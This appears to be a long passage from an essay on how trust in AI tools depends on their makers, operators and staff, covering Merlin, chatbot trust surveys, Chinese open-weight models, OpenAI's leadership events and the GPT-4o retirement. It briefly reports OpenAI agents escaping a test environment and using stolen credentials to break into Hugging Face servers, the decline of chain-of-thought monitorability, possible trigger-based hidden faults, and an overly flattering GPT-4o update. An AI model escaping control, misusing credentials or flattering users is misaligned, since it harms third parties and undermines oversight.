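Users who trusted Merlin still rejected some of its answers. They were warier when it named a species that was rare in the area or one of the small brown birds that even experts confuse. Some compared their photo or recording with the reference examples in the app. Others tried to see a bird they had only heard, or asked more experienced birders. One user never added a bird to their personal list based only on a sound identification.

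A birder can trust the app and still doubt its reports of rare birds. Suppose two species have similar songs, and that of 1,000 recordings, 990 are of the common species and 10 are of the rare one. An app that identifies each species correctly 90 percent of the time will report the rare bird correctly 9 times and wrongly 99 times. Only about 8 percent of its reports of the rare bird are right, compared with nearly all its reports of the common one. Merlin can take location and season into account, which should reduce such errors, but it is still sensible to double-check a surprising result.

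Several users were also reluctant to rely on Merlin when the stakes were higher. Kim and colleagues asked whether they would recommend it to a vet who could not identify a sick bird. Some would, as a first step. Others pointed out that sick birds are often young and hard to identify, or that the app had probably not been trained on pictures of sick ones. Nobody's opinion of the Cornell Lab had changed between the two questions. But all of them were active users, and people who had given up on Merlin might have described both the app and the lab differently.

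### Trust in chatbots by brand

Merlin has one respected maker, so the interviews cannot show what people would think of the same app under another maker's name. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) compares several makers, using a survey of 12,217 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025. Net trust is the percentage who trust a chatbot minus the percentage who distrust it. The last column, calculated from the others, is net trust among only those who had heard of the chatbot.

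| Chatbot | Had heard of it | Trust it | Distrust it | Net trust | Net trust among those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 73% | 29% | 17% | +12 | +16 |
| Gemini (Google) | 50% | 18% | 11% | +7 | +14 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 32% | 12% | 7% | +5 | +16 |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 46% | 12% | 15% | −4 | −9 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 20% | 4% | 8% | −4 | −20 |

Meta AI has the same net score as DeepSeek, which is made by a Chinese company, but far fewer people knew DeepSeek, and those who did distrusted it more. Meta's score suggests that nationality doesn't explain all of this. Meta is American, and its apps, including Facebook and WhatsApp, reach a very large share of the public.

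Most opinions of DeepSeek cannot have come from regular use. About 18 percent of respondents placed it somewhere on a scale from trust to distrust, but only 2 percent used it every week. News coverage, its country of origin or a single trial could account for the rest. Opinion also varied by country. In Argentina, DeepSeek's net trust score was +3, though only 11 percent of people had heard of it. In the UK, more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

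*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) analyses a survey of 405 people in mainland China, conducted between February and April 2025. All had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on competence and reliability (cognitive trust) and on emotional connection (affective trust). They also rated their trust in the government's handling of AI. "Low" and "high" in the table mean one standard deviation below and above the average on that last measure.

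| Type of trust | Trust in government on AI | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People who trusted the government more gave higher ratings to both chatbots. DeepSeek's cognitive trust rating rose by 0.45 points from low to high institutional trust, and ChatGPT's rose by 0.24. The Chinese government has no part in ChatGPT, so about half of DeepSeek's rise may reflect people who give favourable answers to everything, a problem that also affected Nong and Platt's survey of American patients. The difference between the two rises is better evidence of trust transfer. It is larger for affective trust, where DeepSeek gained 0.48 points and ChatGPT only 0.14. That fits the Merlin interviews, since users can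 test a chatbot's competence but have little direct evidence about whether it or its maker means them well.

DeepSeek and ChatGPT also differ in more than their makers. DeepSeek may handle Chinese better, and people in mainland China need a workaround to reach ChatGPT. Those differences could explain why DeepSeek was ahead overall. They don't explain as well why its lead was larger among people who trusted the government more, unless those people also use the two chatbots differently.

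### The same chatbot with an American or a Chinese label

To isolate the effect of the maker's name, researchers have to keep the model the same. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, did this with 403 US adults recruited to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read about a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both companies were fictitious, and all the participants talked to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

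Each participant first rated their agreement with one of two statements: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid. After reading the description, they rated their trust in the chatbot. The chatbot then argued against their position in a three-round text debate, and they rated their agreement again.

The average rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, where higher scores are closer to the chatbot's side. The label did not significantly affect the size of this shift. Liu and colleagues also ruled out a difference as large as 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest they had designed the study to detect. They estimated that the data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one.

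The transcripts show the same pattern as the ratings. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored the position a participant took in each of 1,209 messages, without access to the label the participant had seen. Participants moved about 9 points towards the chatbot's side per round under either label. They also made concessions about equally often, and only 10 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin (4 of 543 in the American group and 6 of 666 in the Chinese group). The results for counter-arguments and anger were inconclusive.

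Only one measure reliably changed with the label. Before the debate, participants rated the Chinese chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on "human-like trust", which covers benevolence and integrity. Their ratings of competence did not differ. The label therefore affected opinions of the same qualities that Merlin's users had inferred from the maker.

The null result warrants some caution. In the fact-checking experiment in the previous section, stated trust and reliance had a correlation of 0.425. If human-like trust affected persuasion that strongly, a drop of 0.26 standard deviations in trust would reduce persuasion by only about 0.11 standard deviations (0.26 × 0.425). The debate study was not designed to detect an effect that small. It also had no group that skipped the debate, so some of the overall shift might have come from people answering the same question twice,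 although this should apply equally to both labels.

Liu and colleagues also excluded 40 people who failed a memory check on what they had read, including the chatbot's name and country. Excluding them ensured that everyone who remained knew the label, but it may have made the groups less alike. Judging by the message counts, 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group.

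### How stated trust and influence can come apart

People can weigh an argument without trusting its source. A participant who suspects ZhengheAI's motives may still find its point about surveillance convincing, because they can judge the reasoning themselves. But if a chatbot gives a crime statistic that the user cannot check, the user has to decide whether to trust it, and the maker's motives become relevant. An experiment with unsupported factual claims might therefore find a larger effect of the label.

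The two measures also concern different things. Participants rated their human-like trust in the system when they had only read about it, and some of the items concerned whether it cared about people. They rated its objectivity after three rounds of conversation with it, and those ratings did not clearly differ by label. Liu and colleagues suggest that people treated the chatbot as a useful tool whatever they thought of its origin.

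Participants were arguably right to respond to both chatbots equally, since both were the same model with the same instructions, but they did not know that. A real developer with a political aim could train a model to present only facts that support it, and each argument might look sound on its own. People who judge only what is on the screen have little protection against this.

Participants also could not choose their chatbot. A label might stop people from opening a Chinese chatbot, even if it has no effect on those who do. This matters because *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a proposal that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, in order to discourage them from doing so. The experiment gives little reason to expect that this disclosure would make customers who keep using the service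 harder to persuade.

### Chinese models on American servers

Some Chinese developers release the weights of their models, the numerical values a model learns in training. Anyone can download such an "open-weight" model, adapt it and run it on their own computers, so the same model can reach users through its Chinese developer or an American deployer. The experiment changed only the label, whereas here the organization running the model changes and the weights can stay the same.

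American companies have adopted these models widely. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes what three of the companies told two committees of the US House of Representatives. The rental platform Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

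The companies may have adopted the models without trusting the developers. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees' report attributes adoption to low cost, easy customization and good performance. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes a letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen had acknowledged similar reasons. A company with skilled engineers can test a model on its own work, so it has less need to trust the developer's claims about the model's ability than a novice birder has to trust Cornell's.

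### Which objections depend on the operator

In their report, the Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, call for keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) lists their original concerns as data security, censorship and the alleged copying of American models. Changing the operator does not affect all of these concerns in the same way.

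Data handling depends mostly on who runs the model. A question typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to DeepSeek. A guest's message to Airbnb's assistant goes to Airbnb's US-based servers, and the committees accept that such an arrangement substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. A person who trusts Airbnb with their data could therefore reasonably refuse to use a Chinese company's app but be comfortable using the same model through Airbnb.

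Anyone who reuses a model also gets the faults in its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, which still carry the original's training and behaviour. Censorship could come from a filter in the developer's app, which isn't included when someone downloads the weights, or from training the model to avoid a subject, which still affects the downloaded model. An American operator can retrain the model or screen its output, but has to know what to look for.

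The committee adds that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. If Airbnb tried 3,000 typical customer questions and found no faults, it could be 95 percent confident that the fault rate was below 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. This is the rule of three, which also gave the upper limit on how often Auto-GCAS interferes. At 80,000 exchanges a day, that rate would still allow up to 80 faulty ones. The test also covers only questions like those in the sample, so it could miss a model that misbehaved only when a question contained a particular phrase.

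Those limits apply to weights from any country, but people judge some developers more likely than others to have put something harmful in the weights or failed to remove it. That is a judgment about the developer's integrity. It is reasonable for the risk of a hidden fault to depend on the maker, even when a model's measured performance is excellent. A general warning about undetected differences doesn't establish how large that risk is with Qwen or Moonshot's models, and it isn't evidence of a particular fault in either.

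The chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. If the findings are correct, they reflect badly on the developers' integrity, and someone might refuse to use their models for that reason, but the copying doesn't make the models' answers less accurate.

Where users can turn when something goes wrong also depends on who runs the model. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. A guest who gets a wrong answer can complain to Airbnb, but Airbnb has no contract under which it could make Alibaba fix the model, so its own engineers have to. Staff departures at Alibaba don't affect the copy Airbnb already runs, but Airbnb could be left with a model that nobody there knows how to repair if it loses the engineers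 who customized it. Alibaba also can't control a copy on someone else's servers, so the experiments of Saffarizadeh and colleagues suggest that less of people's trust in Alibaba should carry over to that copy.

Companies that want new versions of a model still depend on its developer. According to the committee's report, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company that can't quickly replace a model may keep relying on it after losing trust in the developer.

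### When builders and customers do not know the maker

The Cursor case shows how easily people can use a model without knowing who made it. Composer 2 carried Anysphere's branding, and its Chinese origin became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Programmers who had used Composer 2 for weeks had evidence about how well it wrote code. Learning that Moonshot had made the underlying model gave them no reason to revise that evidence, but it did give them a reason to ask how Anysphere had checked for faults that don't show up in everyday use. Until then, any trust they placed in the maker was formed without knowing about Moonshot's role.

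Builders can have the same difficulty with their own suppliers. For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 practitioners who produce or use language models and the systems built on them. The practitioners trusted individuals and organizations as well as technical components. The researchers warn that reliance can become poorly calibrated where one part of the chain meets another, especially if people don't know enough about the chain or if one party has power over another. For example, an engineer may know the colleague who chose a model but not what data it was trained on, or may doubt the model but lack the authority to choose another.

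The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" listing for buyers the models in a product and where they came from. With one, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot from the start. Buyers would know whose integrity matters, but they would still need tests of the finished product to know how well it works, and someone at the seller who can act on the results.

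## OpenAI when its people changed and when its model changed

Most ChatGPT users know that OpenAI makes it, but few know anyone who works there. OpenAI has changed some of its people and its model at different times, which comes close to the two tests suggested for the hospital alert. Its board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and in October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers. Neither event altered a model that people were already using. In August 2025, with Altman still in charge, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT.

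### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered both men jobs, and most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a largely new board, and he formally resumed the job on 29 November.

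The model stayed the same throughout. In December, responding to complaints that GPT-4 had become lazier, OpenAI said it had not updated the model in ChatGPT since 11 November, six days before the dismissal. Users' impressions were therefore a poor guide to whether the model had changed.

The news site The Information reported that more than 100 business customers of OpenAI had contacted its rival Anthropic over the weekend, and that others had approached Google and Cohere. They had no reason to think GPT-4 had become less accurate since Friday, but if 700 people left, it was unclear who would repair an outage, answer a support request or honour a contract. Customers who worried about this were right to look for a second supplier, even if they thought GPT-4 was the best model available. However, contacting a rival did not commit them to switching, and the report did not establish how many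 did.

Later usage figures cannot show whether the crisis did any harm. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in early November 2023 and 200 million in late August 2024, growth of about 7 percent a month. At that rate, new users would have made up for a 2 percent loss in little more than a week. A count of new subscribers would also be misleading, because OpenAI had paused new paid subscriptions on 14 November when it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Customers who had built products on OpenAI's models would have had to rewrite and retest those products to leave, and some probably stayed for that reason alone.

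The crisis is also a weak test because it ended after five days of uncertainty. Nearly all the staff who had threatened to leave stayed, so customers never found out how well the service would have run without them.

Ordinary users could learn about these events only from the news, and the coverage was about Altman's honesty with the board. In March 2024, OpenAI said a law firm's review had found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about product safety. A user who doubted this explanation could reasonably have trusted Altman's promises about later models less, but still had no new evidence about GPT-4.

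### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three employees who worked on safety. The company said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three published a letter on 8 October, and OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals the next day.

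Before the dispute, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it.

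Korbak said a manager had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang's case concerned an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Wang had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

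OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had not disclosed its specific reasons. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke clear rules or OpenAI enforced the rules selectively.

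The reported reactions came mainly from inside the company. The letter describes former colleagues who had become afraid to speak, while ABC News mentions no response from users or customers. That is weak evidence that users didn't care, since a news story is unlikely to mention someone who cancels a subscription.

### What a dismissal can tell a user

A dismissal is not evidence of how accurate a model already in use is. If a company tested the model on its own documents in September and found 92 percent of the answers correct, that result is as reliable after the dismissals as before, provided OpenAI hasn't changed the model it offers under that name.

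It may be evidence about future models and their safeguards. Korbak and Balesni had worked on "chain-of-thought monitorability", which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Korbak and colleagues say this is getting harder with the most advanced models, and Korbak had been looking for the cause of a decline in OpenAI's Astra models. If nobody competent took over this work, a later model could answer questions better than its predecessor and still be harder to supervise. A company that gives an agent its passwords has reason to worry about that, while someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes has little.

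A dismissal can also be evidence about a company's candour, and its strength depends on how often open companies would do the same. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a developer would hide serious faults, and that such a developer is three times as likely as an open one to dismiss staff in these circumstances. The dismissal should raise the customer's estimate to (0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9), or 25 percent. If both kinds of developer are equally likely to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. If OpenAI's account is correct, a customer who has given the company private data might find the dismissals slightly reassuring.

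OpenAI's next actions should be better evidence than either side's account. Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and the researchers feared that their dismissal would become an excuse to break that promise. NPR reports that the company said it still stood by outside evaluation and agreed with the researchers' recommendations. If METR gets the access and can publish what it finds, users will be able to learn about faults without relying on these three people. If the access shrinks, users should trust OpenAI's assurances less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

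### Flat revenue after the dismissals

OpenAI's growth stalled almost exactly when the researchers left. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below internal expectations. These figures come from anonymous sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Forlini (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

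The coincidence is not evidence that the dismissals drove customers away. The report blames the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2, at least in part. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred an Anthropic model for coding, though he praised its ability to operate a computer. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that insiders attributed the flat revenue to customers not increasing their spending. Google and Amazon had also released well-received models in the preceding weeks. If these explanations are right, customers were responding to the available tools. But annualized revenue is a rough measure because it projects a month's or even a day's sales over a year, and it cannot show why any customer spent less.

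Share prices are no better a guide. AI stocks fell on 8 October, the day the researchers published their letter, but Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, attributes the fall to a report about OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI was already losing market share before the dismissals. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4 percent by the end of May. Its audience was still very large, as TechSpot reported in June in *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). A product can gain users while losing share if the market grows fast enough.

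Some people had also turned against the company for other reasons. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes QuitGPT, a boycott over OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. The campaign began months before the dismissals, so people who left ChatGPT afterwards may have done so because of the boycott, the dismissals or neither. To isolate the effect of the dismissals, researchers would need daily usage figures for ChatGPT and its rivals around 1 and 8 October, and a way to tell which users had heard the news.

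### The replacement of GPT-4o

Users' reactions were much easier to see when OpenAI changed the model. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model, and withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February.

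The largest study of the protest, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted them using Wu's definitions. The table covers the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. A post could have two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
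|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalized support and shared history | 11% |
| Other | 2% |

None of these categories is about factual accuracy. The closest is style and quality, but it covers naturalness and empathy as well as how well GPT-4o understood context. "Trust" in the first category mostly means feeling safe and supported. Confiding in the model is a form of trust, but it isn't evidence that people believed its answers about medicine or tax.

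*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) separated attachment from practical dependence more directly. Two researchers coded 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. About 6 percent did both, leaving only 99 posts, about 7 percent, that expressed practical dependence without attachment.

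One user, who complained about GPT-5's manner, wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," and was willing to give up some ability for a more pleasant companion. Another had used GPT-4o as a creative partner, relied on its output, and called its sudden loss a "huge blow to business". Both wanted GPT-4o back, so the number of protesters doesn't indicate how many thought it was more accurate.

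People can judge a chatbot's manner for themselves, but they often need outside evidence to judge its facts. A pleasing manner can also make mistakes easier to accept. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. A user could reasonably enjoy having that version endorse their plans, but had no good reason to rely more on its advice.

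Users could also be mistaken about what had changed. Many described GPT-4o's successors as cold or robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such complaints and did not find a loss of empathy. A difference in tone or in how cautiously a model responds to distress might still make it feel colder to someone used to the old one.

### How far the protest represents ChatGPT's users

The protesters were a very small part of the public. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 of the roughly 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025, and Lai's came from only 381. Many users may have missed GPT-4o without posting about it, but those who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Only 2 percent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, but people who switched may have stopped posting.

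Reactions also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) found that 78 percent of Japanese posts and 38 percent of English ones described the change in terms of attachment.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure measures behaviour, but it understates demand because most users did not pay and could not choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Paying users also had to select GPT-4o because it was not the default, and by then ChatGPT could override their choice during sensitive conversations.

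### When a new model changes trust in the company

The same people ran OpenAI before and after GPT-5 was released, but the change of model still affected how some users saw them. The most common theme in Wu's study, at 15 percent of classifiable posts, was the company's response and whether users could trust the company. Users had learned that OpenAI would remove, without warning, a model they depended on. It was reasonable for them to trust the company less after that, even if GPT-5 was better.

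This also makes it hard to separate dislike of GPT-5 from anger about losing the choice. Lai found that posts describing a clear or forced loss of choice were about twice as likely as others to demand rights or fair treatment, but not detectably more likely to express grief. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, 16 made such demands. Lack of notice cannot explain the whole protest, though, since Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI had announced two weeks ahead. By then the protesters were organized and had already gotten OpenAI to reverse one decision.

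Users who relied on GPT-4o for work also lost their knowledge of when it went wrong, which a higher benchmark score could not replace. Suppose a user had checked 300 of its answers and found 270 correct. The 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on that work would be about 86 to 93 percent. If the user then checked 20 answers from GPT-5 and found 18 correct, the interval would be about 70 to 97 percent. GPT-5 might well be more accurate, but the user would be right to check it more often until they knew its mistakes as well as they had known GPT-4o's.

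## What teams lose when members leave

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, people who had learned where it went wrong could no longer use that knowledge. A team can also lose this kind of knowledge when the person who has it leaves, even if the tool stays the same. Researchers have hardly studied this for AI tools, but they have studied how departures affect other kinds of work.

### What turnover does on average

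Turnover is the share of an organization's staff who leave in a given period. Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, appeared in 2013, and two of them found quite different average correlations between turnover and performance. Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, found −0.03 across 48 samples. Park and Shaw (2013), in *Turnover rates and organizational performance*, found −0.15.

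A correlation of −0.15 means that an organization whose turnover is one standard deviation above average should perform about 0.15 standard deviations below average. If performance follows a bell curve, that puts it at the 44th percentile. With a correlation of −0.03, it would be at the 49th, too close to average for anyone to notice the difference.

The two reviews drew on different studies. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016), in *Collective turnover*, counted only 29 studies that all three meta-analyses had included, and more than 90 papers that only one had. This probably doesn't fully explain why the reviews' results differ, because when Hancock and colleagues pooled the three collections and added newer work, the average correlation across 121 studies was still only −0.04. The reviews may also have corrected or weighted the correlations differently. The reasons people left could matter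 too, since Park and Shaw found a correlation of −0.15 for people who quit but −0.01 for people their employer dismissed.

The effects on the work itself were larger than either average. In the 2013 review by Hancock and colleagues, turnover had a correlation of −0.10 with customer service and −0.12 with quality and safety. The 2016 review found −0.14 for customer outcomes and −0.03 for productivity. It also found a stronger relationship when managers left (−0.14) than when other staff did (−0.05). For a hospital that relies on an alert, quality and safety are more relevant measures than profit, which depends on many other things and takes longer to respond.

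These correlations do not show that departures caused the poor results, because people also leave organizations that are doing badly. In the 2016 review, studies that measured turnover and performance at different times found a correlation of −0.17, compared with −0.06 for studies that measured both at once. That fits the idea that departures do harm, but studies that followed organizations over several periods found no clear relationship. The relationship was also stronger in studies whose authors had predicted it, so the reviewers worried that some authors had written their predictions after seeing the results.

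Some turnover could be useful if weak performers leave or newcomers bring better ideas. The 2016 review described a slight curve in the data as an inverted U, with performance best at moderate turnover. This is weak evidence, because the estimate was only 0.004 and its positive sign would ordinarily mean a U-shaped curve, not an inverted one. Zubanov's *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* found some benefits from turnover at one retail firm and none at another, but costs exceeded benefits at both.

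Departures also tend to come together. The 2016 review found a correlation of 0.35 between turnover and other staff changes, such as transfers and dismissals. Hancock and colleagues think people become readier to leave when they see colleagues go, though a bad employer could also drive out several people independently. Either way, a backup offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose two nurses in a unit understand its alert, and each has a 20 percent chance of leaving within a year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 4 percent. If the second nurse always decides after the first, and the first nurse's departure raises the second's chance of leaving to 40 percent, the chance of losing both is 8 percent.

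A turnover rate counts every departure equally, whether the nurse who left had never used an AI alert or was the only one who knew its faults. An average effect near zero is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a particular person leaves.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Heart surgeons provide better evidence on how much a skilled person's results depend on familiar colleagues and equipment. In Pennsylvania in the mid-1990s, most worked as contractors, and in an average quarter about 30 percent operated at more than one hospital. The nurses, technicians and other operating-room staff usually worked for a single hospital.

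Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, used records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals to test whether a surgeon's practice at one hospital helped their patients at another. They compared the same surgeons at different hospitals at about the same time. This avoided a problem with studies of people who change jobs, whose general experience keeps growing between the periods being compared.

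In the study, surgeons who had recently operated more at a hospital had lower patient death rates there, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's operations at a hospital in the previous quarter was associated with a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower, where the typical predicted risk was 1.8 percent. The same increase in operations at other hospitals was associated with a drop of only 0.01 points, which could easily be chance. The results changed little after also adjusting for the recent death rates of the surgeon and the hospital.

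Huckman and Pisano estimated what would happen if every surgeon who split their time between hospitals operated only at their main one. About 1,400 patients a year would have to change hospitals, and about 12 of the 598 deaths each year would be avoided. The estimate assumes that the hospitals are equally good and that practising in one place causes the better results.

Familiarity is one possible explanation, since surgical teams whose members know each other well can work with very little talk. Another is influence, because a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to insist on its best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano controlled for each surgeon's share of a hospital's operations, practice at that hospital still mattered, but the difference between practice there and elsewhere was no longer statistically clear. They still describe the evidence for familiarity as preliminary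 in the published version of the study, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006). The data also cannot show whether surgeons and staff learned to work together or suited each other from the start.

Although nobody in the study had to leave a hospital for good, it suggests that an expert hired from elsewhere may at first do worse than their record implies. A nurse who handled the same alert well at another hospital would understand the software but wouldn't yet know which of the new unit's sensors come loose or which physicians prefer a call after rounds.

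### Work that follows written procedures

Losing someone with local knowledge should matter less if colleagues can do the work from written instructions. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, examined this using 48 months of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. Higher turnover had a pronounced negative effect on performance in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, but no negative effect in stores whose managers enforced them.

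The stores did not get their managers at random, and managers who enforce procedures may also be better at training new staff. Procedures may also protect against only a limited amount of turnover. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), a study of 30 divisions of one agency, found that performance in tasks with detailed rules improved with turnover up to a point and then got worse.

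Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that consists of repeating known tasks. Much of the work around a hospital alert fits this description. Duke wrote down the steps for phoning a physician and tracking treatment, and a new nurse could follow them. It is harder to write instructions for noticing that an alert has started to fail in a new way. Instructions can also become outdated. If a departing nurse leaves a note telling colleagues to ignore alerts from one bed because its sensor is faulty, somebody has to remember to remove the note when the sensor is replaced.

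### Knowing who knows what

Members of a team do not all need to know the same things if they know whom to ask. Psychologists call this shared knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory." On the hospital unit, one nurse might know the alert's usual false alarms and another might know how it behaves with kidney patients. Everyone else can remember which nurse to ask instead of learning the details. But when one of the two nurses leaves, the team loses what that nurse knew, and its members may still act as if someone knew it.

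Lewis and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, replaced some of the members of laboratory groups. The remaining members tended to keep their original group's division of knowledge, even though it no longer fitted the people they were working with. This made the groups coordinate less efficiently and perform worse. A supplementary study suggested that groups could avoid the problem if the remaining members first thought about what they collectively knew.

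A hospital unit could easily make the same mistake. The nurses might expect the newcomer to check the alerts because the person who left used to, while the newcomer assumes that someone has already checked the ones on the screen. An entirely new team might at least realize that nobody was checking. A short meeting after a departure to go over who now does what with the alerts could prevent this.

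### What a handover can preserve

Hospital staff hand over patients several times a day, and a structured handover can reduce mistakes. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied I-PASS, a handover programme for resident physicians at nine hospitals. The physician going off shift states how ill each patient is, summarizes the case, lists what needs doing and explains what to do if things go wrong. The physician taking over then repeats back the main points.

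The study covered 10,740 admissions. After the hospitals introduced the programme, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harms fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Harms that staff could not have prevented stayed about the same, so the improvement probably did not come from having healthier patients. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine. The programme also included training and feedback, so the handover format may not have caused the whole reduction.

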